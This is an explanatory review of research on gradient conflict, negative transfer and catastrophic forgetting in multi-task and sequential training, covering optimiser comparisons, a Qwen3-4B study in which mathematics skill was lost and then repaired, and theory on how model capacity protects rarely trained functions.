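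The averages hide trade-offs between tasks. On the hardest version of Cityscapes, IMTL reduced the drop in the main pixel-classification score from 16.8% with the plain sum of losses to 2.8%, but it also reduced the improvement in separating objects from 3.5% to 1.2%. By the standard of Xin and colleagues, IMTL could simply have moved along the trade-off curve, though most people would prefer its position there.

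Gama and Grassi found that these results tracked the cosine between each task's gradient and the average direction, averaged over tasks. This average was about 0.7 for the easy problems, 0.45 for three-task Cityscapes and 0.3 for QM9, and the plain sum fell further behind as it dropped.

The number of tasks may explain most of this apparent evidence for the conflict hypothesis. If N gradients are perpendicular and equally long, each has a cosine of 1/√N with their average. That is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. Unequal lengths lower the average cosine further. The observed ranking could therefore arise even if no two tasks had gradients with a negative inner product. The ranking may still help a developer judge when equal weights are risky, but it does not show that opposing gradients cause the harm.

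### What happens when conflict varies

None of these optimiser comparisons directly tests whether more conflict leads to a worse result. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) separates the effect of joint training on a task's progress on its training examples from its effect on generalisation, meaning performance on unseen examples. The conflict hypothesis explains the first effect fairly directly, and people who use it to explain negative transfer usually assume that the second follows.

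They tested networks in several settings, including digits and letters, 20 classification tasks from the CIFAR-100 image collection, face attributes, street scenes, and the GLUE collection of language tasks. The networks shared most of their parameters and had a small separate output part for each task. After choosing the training hyperparameters on held-out data, they ran each configuration with three random seeds.

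They also built a case where they expected to know in advance whether the second task would help. They split a collection of clothing photographs into two halves of 25,000 and used the first half as the target task. In one joint run, the second task was the other half with its correct labels, which should help. In another, it was that same half with its labels randomly shuffled, so there was nothing useful to learn from it. The correct labels improved test accuracy on the target task, and the shuffled labels reduced it.

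With shuffled labels, jointly and separately trained networks differed in test accuracy at the same training loss, so the damage did not come only from slower learning of the target task. Joint training had also changed what the network learned on the way to a given loss. This change happened early, since the accuracy gap was already visible when the loss was more than a thousand times its final value. Mueller and colleagues saw the same pattern in the other settings, both for tasks that gained from joint training and for tasks that lost.

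They then tested whether the gap could be explained by any of three properties of training that earlier work had linked to generalisation: how sharply the loss rises around the current weights, how much gradients vary between examples, and the Fisher information early in training, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. None of them distinguished the tasks that joint training helped from those it hurt. On CIFAR-100, for example, joint training lowered accuracy on fruits and vegetables by 8.8 points and raised it on large herbivores by 3.9, but both tasks ended at sharper points of the loss.

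Finally, they varied the amount of conflict by training each of three CIFAR-100 tasks (flowers, fish and a group of vehicles) with many random sets of 1, 4, 9 or 19 other tasks. They measured conflict by the cosine between the target task's gradient and the combined gradient, averaged over 200 batches, with a lower cosine meaning more conflict. More conflict went with a sharper loss, more variable gradients and higher Fisher information, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 in magnitude. In this sense the hypothesis holds, because tasks that conflict more with their companions do train less smoothly.

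Gradient conflict did not predict test accuracy on flowers or vehicles, where the correlations were about 0.2 and not significantly different from zero. The fish task reached its highest accuracy when trained alongside the set of tasks whose gradients conflicted most with its own.

The number of tasks in each set probably helps explain the fish result. The combined gradient includes the target's own gradient, and the cosine between the two tends to fall as tasks are added, as in the Cityscapes and QM9 comparison. Sets with more conflict may therefore often have been larger, which gave the network more images from which to learn general features. The experiment does not show that conflict helps a task, but it does show that low conflict would have been a poor basis for choosing which tasks to train with fish.

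Conflict might also help by preventing overfitting. In *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, Jeong and Yoon (2025) tried Shi and colleagues' remedy, which splits the shared layers with the most conflict into separate layers for each task. This led to overfitting in their vision transformers. Jeong and Yoon still think conflict is a cause of negative transfer, but prefer to deal with it by adjusting the signals inside the network.

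### How much conflict is just noise?

Two batches from the same task can also give conflicting gradients, because each batch is a small sample. *MorphAct* (2026) measured this in a robot-control model with 65 tasks. Gradients had a negative cosine in about 48% of comparisons between different tasks and in 39% to 43% of comparisons between separate batches from the same task, so most of the conflicts between tasks would have occurred even if every task had been the same. The largest rise in one task's loss after a single step on another was 0.80%.

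Tasks can still help each other when their gradients conflict moderately often. In *MTV* (2026), a study of one image network with several objectives, the gradients conflicted (had a negative cosine) in 16% to 24% of batches, depending on the pair of objectives. The average cosines were still positive, from 0.14 to 0.27, and the pairs benefited from joint training. Counting negative cosines can easily overstate the harm to such a network.

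Averaging over many batches removes much of the noise, and under the right conditions gradients can then help predict which tasks benefit from joint training. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. The cosine between two tasks' gradients correlated at 0.71 with the benefit of training the tasks together. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%.

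They attribute the failures elsewhere to tasks sharing too few inputs. They took a dataset in which every molecule had a label for every task and split it so that tasks shared fewer and fewer molecules. When tasks shared more than about 40% of their molecules, gradient similarity closely tracked how strongly the measured properties were related. Below 30%, this relationship was indistinguishable from noise.

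This may help to reconcile them with Mueller and colleagues, whose CIFAR-100 tasks used entirely different images. It would also be a problem for language models, where a coding task and a translation task rarely share any text. But Zhang and Cheng go too far in concluding that gradients on separate inputs carry no information about how tasks are related. The inner product of two tasks' gradients still gives the first-order effect that a step on one task has on the other's loss, even when the inputs differ. Separate inputs do make it harder to infer a lasting relation between the tasks from that effect.

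### Tests on transformers and language models

Many recent designs for models that both interpret and generate images aim to reduce gradient conflict. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested the assumption behind these designs on small transformers of about three to seven million parameters. The models learned to produce coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about such grids. The 63 main runs covered seven ways of combining the gradients, three data mixtures and three seeds.

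The amount of conflict after 200 of the 900 training steps had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the final score (95% confidence interval −0.46 to +0.08). The training loss at about the same stage predicted the final score better, with a correlation of −0.42. One method never learned to produce grids, yet its conflict statistics looked ordinary. MGDA failed as the two-weight example would suggest. The gradient for producing grids was much shorter than the other, so MGDA favoured it. The model produced grids perfectly but answered only 39% of questions correctly, compared with 63% under the plain sum.

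Suppressing the gradient conflict in these models did not improve the trade-off, but there was little conflict to begin with. The measure of conflict, which averages the size of the negative cosines over groups of parameters and counts positive ones as zero, started at 0.005. The experiment therefore does not show whether removing stronger conflict would help.

Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for conflict-reducing optimisers, in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, each with four to eight billion parameters, on 1,630 examples translated into eight languages. Conflicts clustered in particular layers, often early or late ones, so the researchers applied PCGrad, MGDA or a third method, CAGrad, separately within each block of parameters. CAGrad stays close to the average gradient while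 doing more for the task that would otherwise improve least.

On all four models, all three methods beat fine-tuning with equal amounts of each language. The average gain was 0.8 to 1.8 points in the eight training languages and 0.9 to 2.7 points in five others. These gains, on language models of practical size, count against the view that such optimisers never help.

The evidence is weaker on why these methods help. Hoang and colleagues compared them with ordinary and language-balanced fine-tuning, but not with a range of fixed language weights, so the Pareto-curve objection remains open. On both Qwen models, the average in the training languages fell slightly below the original model's with balanced fine-tuning, but rose above it with the special optimisers. Better regularisation could have the same effect. Three quite different rules also gave similar gains, which suggests that the details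 of removing conflict may not matter much.

In language models too, tasks may suffer in joint training even when the cosine between their gradients is positive. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) associates supervised fine-tuning with conflict in its title, but derives a positive cosine between tasks for it, assuming that all the gradients share a dominant direction.

Shared components may predict which tasks suffer better than conflicting gradients do. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks in three models from the Qwen2 and Llama families. It used attribution patching to find the components that mattered for each task, then fine-tuned on one task and tested the other. Performance on the second task usually fell, and it fell further when the tasks shared more of their important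 components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning prevented part of the drop.

The experiment trained the model on one task at a time, so it does not directly explain negative transfer in joint training. Freezing components also limits how much training can change the model, and a comparison with freezing an equally large random set would show how much of the recovery depends on the shared components. Still, unlike the cosine studies, the result connects the damage to parts of the network that the second task uses.

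Someone who wants to protect a function such as subject-verb agreement during training on code can use the inner product of the two tasks' gradients to detect when the next small step will raise the agreement loss. This requires averaging the inner product over many batches and comparing it with a baseline from repeated batches of the same task. The measurement cannot predict the result of thousands of steps, because both gradients change along the way. Scoring the model on the cabinet sentences every few hundred steps usually takes less compute than calculating separate gradients, and it measures the harm directly.

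## Why can a function be damaged when gradients look nearly orthogonal?

A cosine near zero between two tasks' gradients is weak evidence that the tasks don't interfere with each other. In a large model, unrelated directions normally have a cosine near zero. The cosine is also near zero when agreement in some parts of the network offsets strong conflicts in others.

### What a cosine near zero can hide

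The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. For four billion weights, that is about 0.000016. A cosine of 0.01 is more than 600 times this chance level, though it would look like zero on a graph running from −1 to 1. Real gradients are concentrated in some directions, which raises the chance level and is another reason to use repeated batches of the same task as the baseline.

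Small conflicts between gradients can also add up over many steps. If two gradients are equally long and have a cosine of −0.01, each step on B undoes 1% of the progress from one step on A. As long as the gradients stay the same, 300 steps on B undo the progress from three steps on A, or from thirty if B's gradient is ten times as long as A's.

Suppose a network has two modules, and the gradients for tasks A and B each have length 1 in each module. If the cosine between them is +0.5 in the first module and −0.5 in the second, the inner products cancel and the cosine for the whole network is zero. With plain gradient steps on B, the two modules' effects on loss A also cancel to first order. But many optimisers rescale the gradient. If the optimiser moves the second module twice as far as the first, a step on B raises loss A, because the increase from the second module is larger than the decrease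 from the first.

The chance level also explains why people expected unrelated training to be safe. If a function is sensitive to 1,000 directions out of four billion, a random update puts only about one four-millionth of its squared length into them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) formalised this argument in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, but then argued that real updates do not stay random, because the new task's curvature can steer training into the sensitive directions.

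An example with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Let loss A be 50x² and loss B be −y − xy, and start at (0, 0). The gradient of B there is (0, −1), so training on B at first moves only y, which has no effect on A. But once y has grown, the slope of B in the x direction is −y, so training also increases x, which raises loss A. After a short time t, y is about t, x is about t²/2 and loss A is about 12.5t⁴. Training for twice as long therefore makes loss A about sixteen times as large.

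Springer and colleagues proved that damage grows at least this fast early in training if a function depends on a few sharply curved directions and the curvature of the new loss steers training towards them. They call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but whether a particular pair of tasks meets them has to be tested. Their proof also assumes the model starts out perfect at the function.

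If curvature can damage a function even when gradients look nearly orthogonal, removing training examples with conflicting gradients may not protect it. Consistent with this, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning examples weakened language models' safety training about equally whether the researchers took them from the top of a ranking by gradient, from the bottom, or at random.

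### A model that lost its mathematics

The most detailed case comes from reinforcement learning. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, with 5,120 examples of each. The checkpoint kept from each stage was the one that did best on that stage's validation questions. The last row of the table shows the results after a repair, which was a further round of training on mathematics alone.

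| After training on | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Mathematics again | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

The mathematics stage raised the mathematics score by 6.9 points, and the next two stages lowered it by 8.8. The score fell on all five benchmarks in the average, while later stages barely reduced performance on code and question answering.

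Ding and colleagues found that the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero, but they measured it in a separate run that trained on all four domains together. In that run, the mathematics score reached 64.80, only about two points below that of a model trained on mathematics alone. The large drop occurred in sequential training, where the gradients may have been related differently.

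Ding and colleagues found consistent conflict between gradients in some places within single attention and MLP modules, and consistent agreement in others. The gradient cosines within modules were also small, so the model was not a strong example of the cancellation described above. They treat the module results only as a hint that the interference is local.

### Different edits to neurons that both tasks use

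Ding and colleagues next looked at which weights had changed in four copies of the original model, each trained on one domain. In each copy, 77–89% of the weights had changed by less than a ten-millionth. For each domain, they then took the 10% of neurons in each layer that had changed most. The Jaccard overlap between these sets was below 0.19 for every pair of domains.

The paper calls an overlap of 0.19 weak, but random sets of the same size would have an overlap of only about 0.05. An overlap of 0.19 means that about a third of the most-changed neurons in one set are also in the other. The result does rule out the idea that all domains change the same neurons.

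The overlap was much larger for the neurons that the domains use. Ding and colleagues ranked neurons by their average activation on each domain's examples and again took the top 10% in each layer. Mathematics and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, so they shared about two thirds of their most active neurons. Writing had an overlap of only 0.263 to 0.296 with the other domains. Training on question answering can therefore change neurons that mathematics relies on, even if mathematics training did not change them.

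This fits the pattern of damage fairly well. When training on writing came directly after training on mathematics, the mathematics score was 67.16, no worse than before. But Ding and colleagues did not ablate the shared neurons to check whether mathematics depends on them, and some neurons may be active on nearly all text.

When two domains share active neurons, training on one can help or harm the other. Training on code alone, for example, raised the mathematics score by more than 16 points. To distinguish the two cases, Ding and colleagues took the neurons that were among the most changed by training on each domain, and calculated the cosine between the two changes to each neuron's weights. For code and mathematics, the average cosine was positive throughout the network. For mathematics and question answering, it was negative in layers 3 to 6 and positive in layers 14 to 21.

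Direction may plausibly distinguish help from harm, but the evidence comes mainly from these two pairs, and one of them gives mixed evidence. The effect also depends on the model's starting point. Question answering lowered the mathematics score by 6.6 points when it followed mathematics training, but raised it from 43.19 to 55.31 when the model trained on question answering first. Perhaps early training on any reasoning task teaches general habits. A model trained on mathematics would already have those habits, so only the harmful part of the change would remain.

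Training on mathematics after question answering produced a mathematics score of 65.33 and left the question answering score almost unchanged at 63.00. Differences in curvature could explain why the results depended on the order of training.

### Refreshing and rolling back

After the writing stage, Ding and colleagues trained the model on mathematics again. This restored the mathematics score to 66.04 and lowered the writing score by half a point. Retraining on a mixture of all four domains instead brought mathematics back only to 63.54. Retraining on mathematics alone also gave the best average over the four domains, 66.39, compared with 65.62 for joint training from the start.

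The refresh was short compared with training on all four domains, but not much shorter than the original mathematics stage. The chosen checkpoints came after 135 steps of the refresh and 180 steps of the original stage. The refresh gained 8.4 points and the original stage 6.9, so relearning was faster, but not by enough to show that the old mechanism had survived intact. Refreshing one skill for too long can also harm another. In another run, a brief return to code training improved code with little harm to mathematics, while a longer one visibly lowered the mathematics score.

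Rollback requires no further training. Ding and colleagues took the model trained on question answering and reset some of its weights to their values from before that stage. They prioritised neurons that both tasks activate strongly and that question-answering training had changed a lot, in a direction opposed to the change from mathematics training.

Resetting a selected 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics score, whereas resetting a random 1.3% made mathematics slightly worse. With attention weights included and the budget raised to 9.8%, rollback recovered 57.4% of the loss and lowered question answering by only 0.13 points. Undoing the whole stage would have lowered it by 1.81 points. These results are better evidence than the overlaps because they come from an intervention.

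It is less clear that the selection rule found the right neurons. Choosing them by shared activation alone, with the same number from each layer, also recovered 20.4%. Using only the other two criteria recovered 18.3%, a difference of 0.14 points on the benchmarks. Choosing the right layers may matter as much as choosing the right neurons within them. Ding and colleagues reported a random comparison for the small rollback but not for the large one.

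*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tested whether freezing shared components could prevent the damage, rather than repair it afterward. The benefit ranged from 2% to 84% across combinations of models and tasks, which suggests that shared components account for much of the damage in some cases and hardly any in others.

### Is the damaged direction unusually sensitive?

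Ding and colleagues attribute the damage to small weight changes in directions where the mathematics loss curves sharply. To test this, they nudged the model forwards and backwards along the part of the change that the 9.8% rollback removes, and measured how the gradient of the mathematics loss changed. They did the same for random selections of weights.

In the model that had just finished the mathematics stage, curvature along the rollback direction was 4.5 times as high as for a random selection with the same number of units in each layer, and 7.4 times as high as for one that matched only the totals. With a smaller nudge, the ratios were about 4 and 5, so the model seems unusually sensitive to changes along this direction at that point.

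Later measurements support the explanation less well. After 150 steps of question answering, the ratios had fallen to 1.3 and 2.2. At the checkpoint that Ding and colleagues chose for the end of the stage, curvature was negative along the rollback direction but positive for both random selections. An average of the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones determines the damage, but they did not measure it. The probe shows that question answering pushed the model in a direction that was sensitive at the start, but not how much of the drop this sensitivity caused.

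All these results come from single training runs, so another random seed might give a different drop or a different ranking of repairs. Ding and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from Microsoft. Training on question answering lowered its mathematics score only from 48.14 to 47.56, and 45 steps of refresh raised it to 48.76. A fall of 0.6 points in one run is too small to count as a replication of the damage.

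### Interference between successive steps

In real training, each step starts from weights that the previous step changed. Lin and colleagues therefore studied how a step on chat changes the effects of a step on mathematics immediately before it.

They ran 32 short experiments on Qwen3-4B, each with one training step on mathematics followed by one on chat. On a set of mathematics answers, they recorded the log-probability of each token before, between and after the two steps. If the first step lowers a token's log-probability by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2, the token contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to a measure they call backtracking. They averaged these contributions over all tokens in the answers, counting the others as zero.

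They then compared backtracking with the damage from the chat step, which they measured on separate mathematics problems. The rank correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69), compared with −0.19 for conflict between the full gradients. In these models, large contributions from different modules did cancel in the full cosine, much as in the two-module example. Measuring conflict within groups of modules undid that cancellation but still did not predict the damage, with a correlation of −0.22.

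The result suggests that a step's effect on the model's outputs is more informative than the angle of its gradient. But the confidence interval almost reaches zero, and the experiments changed only the last transformer block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the weights. They also measured damage by the loss on answers the model had written earlier, which can rise without the model getting worse at mathematics.

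Backtracking can be observed only after both steps, so Lin and colleagues tried to predict it from the first step alone. Among tokens that the first step had made less likely, they ranked those whose probability fell most as the most likely to rebound. This ranking scored 0.567, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They still used it in a training method that discourages such rebounds. The method's average score over four domains was 5.7% higher than that of the best competing method on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only 0.9% higher on the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base.

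### When one task has most of the data

When gradients are nearly perpendicular, harm can also have a more ordinary cause. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained small networks to predict an alloy's electrical resistivity, its hardness, and whether it forms a glass. The data had 52,388 samples for resistivity but only 800 for hardness, and few alloys had more than one label.

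Kang scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Joint training lowered the score for hardness from 0.832 to 0.694 in one design and 0.724 in another. The average cosine between the gradients for resistivity and hardness was −0.0002.

To test whether the imbalance caused the harm, Kang repeated joint training with fewer resistivity samples.

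| Resistivity samples | R² for hardness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

With 1,000 resistivity samples, joint training did no harm, and with 5,000 it did better than training on hardness alone. Imbalance therefore explains most of the damage in this case. If the batches of 32 were random, about 62% of them contained no hardness samples. In those steps, the network trained only on resistivity, with nothing to correct any harm to hardness. Most other batches had only one or two hardness samples, so the hardness gradient used in any comparison was very noisy.

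Kang also attributes the damage to conflicting gradients, because PCGrad raised R² for hardness from 0.761 to 0.855. Gradients can conflict in this way despite a tiny average cosine if one is much longer than the other. The individual cosines had a spread of 0.028, and at a cosine of −0.028, a resistivity gradient 36 times as long as the hardness gradient would cancel all the first-order progress on hardness. PCGrad would remove that effect, but better weights on the two losses might also remove it.

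A third explanation, that the two properties need incompatible features, fits the results poorly. Kang trained a network on resistivity, froze its shared layers and trained only a new output part for hardness. This reached 0.860, far better than ordinary joint training. Features learned for resistivity were evidently good enough for hardness, as long as the shared weights were kept fixed.

### Does forgetting peak at intermediate similarity?

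If tasks do harm by using the same neurons in different ways, tasks that are very different or nearly identical should interfere little. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) had reached this conclusion for image networks several years earlier, starting from two results that seemed to contradict each other. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less if it next learned two more objects than if it learned two animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, later training on objects harmed the old object classes more than the animal classes.

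Their explanation was that the first network had never been trained to tell animals from objects, so it represented them in similar ways, and even animals were only moderately different from what it had already learned. The second network had learned to represent the two groups differently, which protected its knowledge of animals when it trained on objects.

Ramasesh and colleagues supported this with a simple model in which only the last layer keeps learning. Training on a new example then changes the output for an old example in proportion to both the overlap between their features and the network's remaining error on the new example. The old output doesn't change if the features don't overlap, and it changes little if the new task is the same as the old one, because little error remains. As a rough illustration, let the overlap be s and the error 1 − s. The damage is then s(1 − s), which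 is zero when s is 0 or 1 and greatest when s is one half.

One experiment tested the prediction by blending images and labels from the first task with those from a very different second task. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021), Lee, Goldt and Saxe found the same peak while controlling similarity exactly. They trained a small "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, and defined similarity as the cosine between the teachers' input weights. The student had a separate output layer for each teacher and enough neurons to learn both, so lack of capacity could not explain the forgetting.

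They also showed that the loss depends on how the tasks are similar and when it is measured. Two tasks can use the same features but combine them differently, or use different features in similar combinations. Tasks that were very similar in both their features and their combinations caused the largest temporary loss, but much of it later disappeared. By the end of training, moderately similar tasks had caused the most lasting loss. A developer who tests a model soon after a new training stage begins could therefore blame the wrong kind of training data.

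Later work supports the peak only under certain conditions. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) explains it as a trade-off between reusing neurons that already serve the old task and activating spare ones. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives a peak for linear regression, provided the model has enough spare parameters.

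*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separately varied how many features two tasks share and whether the tasks use those features in the same way. When the tasks shared no features, almost no forgetting occurred. When they shared all their features, accuracy fell by 0.21 if they used them identically, 0.33 if they used them in opposite ways, and 0.36 if the features were uninformative for the second task. These results support the view that both overlap and direction matter, although opposite use did slightly less damage than uninformative features.

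The peak can also disappear. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), it appeared when the network's neurons had not yet specialised. Once they had, forgetting simply decreased as the tasks became more similar. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) also found more forgetting for less similar image tasks, with no peak. That study measured similarity by how many classes the tasks shared. Even tasks with no shared classes may use many of the same visual features, so the study may have covered only part of the range of similarity that Ramasesh and colleagues studied.

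For language models, the evidence tends to count against the peak. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared tasks by their function vectors, internal signals that lead a model to carry out a particular task. Training on one task damaged another more when their vectors were less similar. The opposite appeared in Qwen3-4B, where mathematics and question answering had the most active neurons in common of any pair and suffered the most damage. Both results may be right because they use different measures of similarity, but neither gives developers a threshold below which further training is safe.

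## Does a larger model protect functions that are rarely trained?

When a network trains on many tasks at once, a larger one is more likely to learn and keep a function that its training data rarely use. Larger models also often forget less when they are later trained on other data, but the evidence for this is mixed, and unused capacity alone does not protect a function.

### Frequency times strength

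In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied joint training in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. A shared encoder of width N compresses the input to N numbers, and a separate decoder for each task turns these numbers into an answer. Each task depends on certain directions in the input, called features, and no two tasks share a feature.

A feature's strength is how much its task's loss falls when the encoder keeps the feature. The total loss is therefore the sum of strength times task frequency over all the features the encoder drops. Huang and colleagues call this product a feature's utility, and the best encoder of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

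Suppose a common task has five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25, and a rare function has one feature of strength 1. The table shows the utilities when the rare function makes up 5% or 12% of the training examples.

| Feature | Rare function at 5% | Rare function at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Common, first | 0.950 | 0.880 |
| Common, second | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| Common, third | 0.106 | 0.098 |
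| Common, fourth | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Common, fifth | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| Rare | 0.050 (ranks fifth) | 0.120 (ranks third) |

When the rare function accounts for 5% of training, an encoder of width four loses it and one of width five keeps it. At 12%, a width of three is enough. The width-four encoder loses the rare function at 5% because learning the common task's fourth feature reduces the total loss more than keeping the rare function does. It has enough capacity to represent the rare function, since even an encoder of width one would learn it if trained on nothing else.

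Huang and colleagues checked the rule by training networks on 32 tasks. When each task had a single feature, a network of width N learned the N most common tasks, to the precision that the tested widths allowed. When some tasks needed more features than others, utility predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone did not. Networks trained for ten times as long still did not learn the remaining tasks.

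### When a rare feature can displace a common one

A second result is that common tasks push the shared weights less once the network has fitted them. Let μ₁ be the largest utility among their features and δ the total utility of those the encoder has not yet captured. Their combined gradient then has length at most 2√(μ₁δ). In the example at 5%, δ is 0.203 once the encoder has captured the first two common features, so the limit is 0.88. With four features the limit falls to 0.38, and with all five it is zero.

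This is only an upper limit. An encoder that holds exactly the four best common features cannot improve on the common task, so that task's gradient is already zero, even though δ is still 0.038. The outcome for the rare function depends on what happens when a rare example disturbs this solution.

Suppose the disturbance turns the direction that holds the weakest common feature by an angle θ towards the rare feature. Huang and colleagues show that the total loss changes by

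(utility of the weakest common feature − utility of the rare feature) × sin²θ

At width four, this change is (0.059 − 0.050) sin²θ, which is positive, so further training turns the direction back. At width five, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the change is negative and the rare feature replaces the fifth common feature. The rare function survives, and the common task's performance gets slightly worse. An encoder of width six can represent both features.

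### What happens between rare examples

If a narrow encoder keeps undoing what it learns from rare examples, it should lose more when those examples are further apart. When a single neuron has turned slightly from the common feature towards the rare one, each step on the common task multiplies the angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.001, 88% of the angle remains after 64 steps but only 8% after 1,280. Huang and colleagues found that with a second neuron, each neuron specialised in one task and the rare task stayed learned.

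An experiment with larger networks varied how long the rarest task went untrained while keeping its overall frequency constant. The task was withheld for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then all the missed examples were put into one batch. After the longest gap, they made up roughly 400 of the batch's 512 examples.

Longer gaps between the batches that trained the rare function weakened it at every network width, but far more in narrow networks. These learned some of the function from each such batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, which Huang and colleagues call an update-and-forget loop, while wide networks retained enough for later batches to add to. Performance on the common tasks barely changed.

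The training program capped the length of each gradient, so the network may have learned less from one concentrated batch than it would have from the same examples seen separately. This could explain part of the effect. The decay between batches is better evidence of forgetting because Huang and colleagues observed it directly.

### Language models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters

To test whether language models behave the same way, Huang and colleagues pretrained models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the open OLMo design. They trained them on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with one of two artificial tasks inserted.

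Both tasks used 100 tokens chosen at random, each assigned a number from 0 to 99 that the model never saw. Each example had three tokens. In the comparison task, the third token showed whether the first token's number was smaller than the second's. In the modular addition task, the third token was the one whose number equalled the sum of the first two numbers, modulo 100. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs were held out for testing, so a model had to learn the hidden order or the arithmetic to do well on them.

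The inserted examples ranged in frequency from roughly a thousand per batch (7.8 × 10⁻³) to one every ten batches (2.4 × 10⁻⁸). When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of different sizes with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task, though larger models needed less data to reach it. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued. On modular addition, only the larger models generalised to unseen pairs, and only when the examples were relatively frequent.

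The gap between insertions mattered here too. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave a higher loss on the comparison task than inserting one example in every batch.

Huang and colleagues also looked for interference in the gradients. In the first MLP layer, they selected the neurons with the largest gradients for the comparison task, then measured the cosine similarity between the task's gradient on those neurons and the gradient from unrelated text. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and about 0.0001 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. They concluded that there is less interference in larger models.

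The numbers support this less directly than they seem to. An average of 0.10 is positive, so it does not indicate conflict. The spread is stronger evidence, because it shows that unrelated text pushed the small model's task neurons much more erratically. Some of that difference is due to size alone. Each neuron in the larger model has about eleven times as many incoming weights, so for the same number of neurons, chance cosines would be about 3.3 times smaller, whereas the observed spread was 4.5 times smaller.

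The gradient measurement covers a few selected neurons and one artificial task. All the models also shared one pretraining recipe, including the learning rate, and tuning the rate for each size might have narrowed the gap between them. The behavioural results are more convincing, especially since they match the theory. They also suggest that including more examples of the rare task is a cheaper remedy than using a larger model.

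### Sharp thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the same competition for capacity in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of the Pythia design on the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. At 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

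Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack: the model gives capacity to whatever lowers the loss most per unit of space. If every biography is equally valuable, they all become worth learning at about the same point, so a small change in model size or data can greatly change how many the model learns. A similar threshold appeared when models had to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to facts.

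One of their remedies was to discard some of the biographies at random. The remaining biographies then appeared more often, and the model memorised more biographies in total. This suggests that, for a rarely trained function, a few examples repeated often may work better than many seen rarely, as long as those few are enough to teach the general rule.

### Why spare capacity need not help in fine-tuning

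During joint training, a rare function benefits because the gradients from other tasks are weak and the model keeps seeing examples of the function. Fine-tuning on new data removes both advantages. The new task has a large gradient because the model has not yet learned it, and the old function's frequency falls to zero, so its utility does too.

The old function can then weaken even if the network has room for both it and the new one. Suppose one direction of the encoder holds a rare function's only feature and another direction is unused. Fine-tuning trains the encoder on a new feature that overlaps slightly and equally with both directions. The gradient turns an equal mixture of the two towards the new feature, so the encoder loses half the strength of the old feature, even though the unused direction alone could have held the new one.

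In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models mainly on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish. When the researchers did little to preserve the models' earlier predictions, all the models, including those with spare capacity, learned Spanish but forgot severely.

They then added a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. A model with six million parameters, pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, could now improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could still improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. So a model with spare capacity could keep its old ability, but only when training included the penalty. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters.

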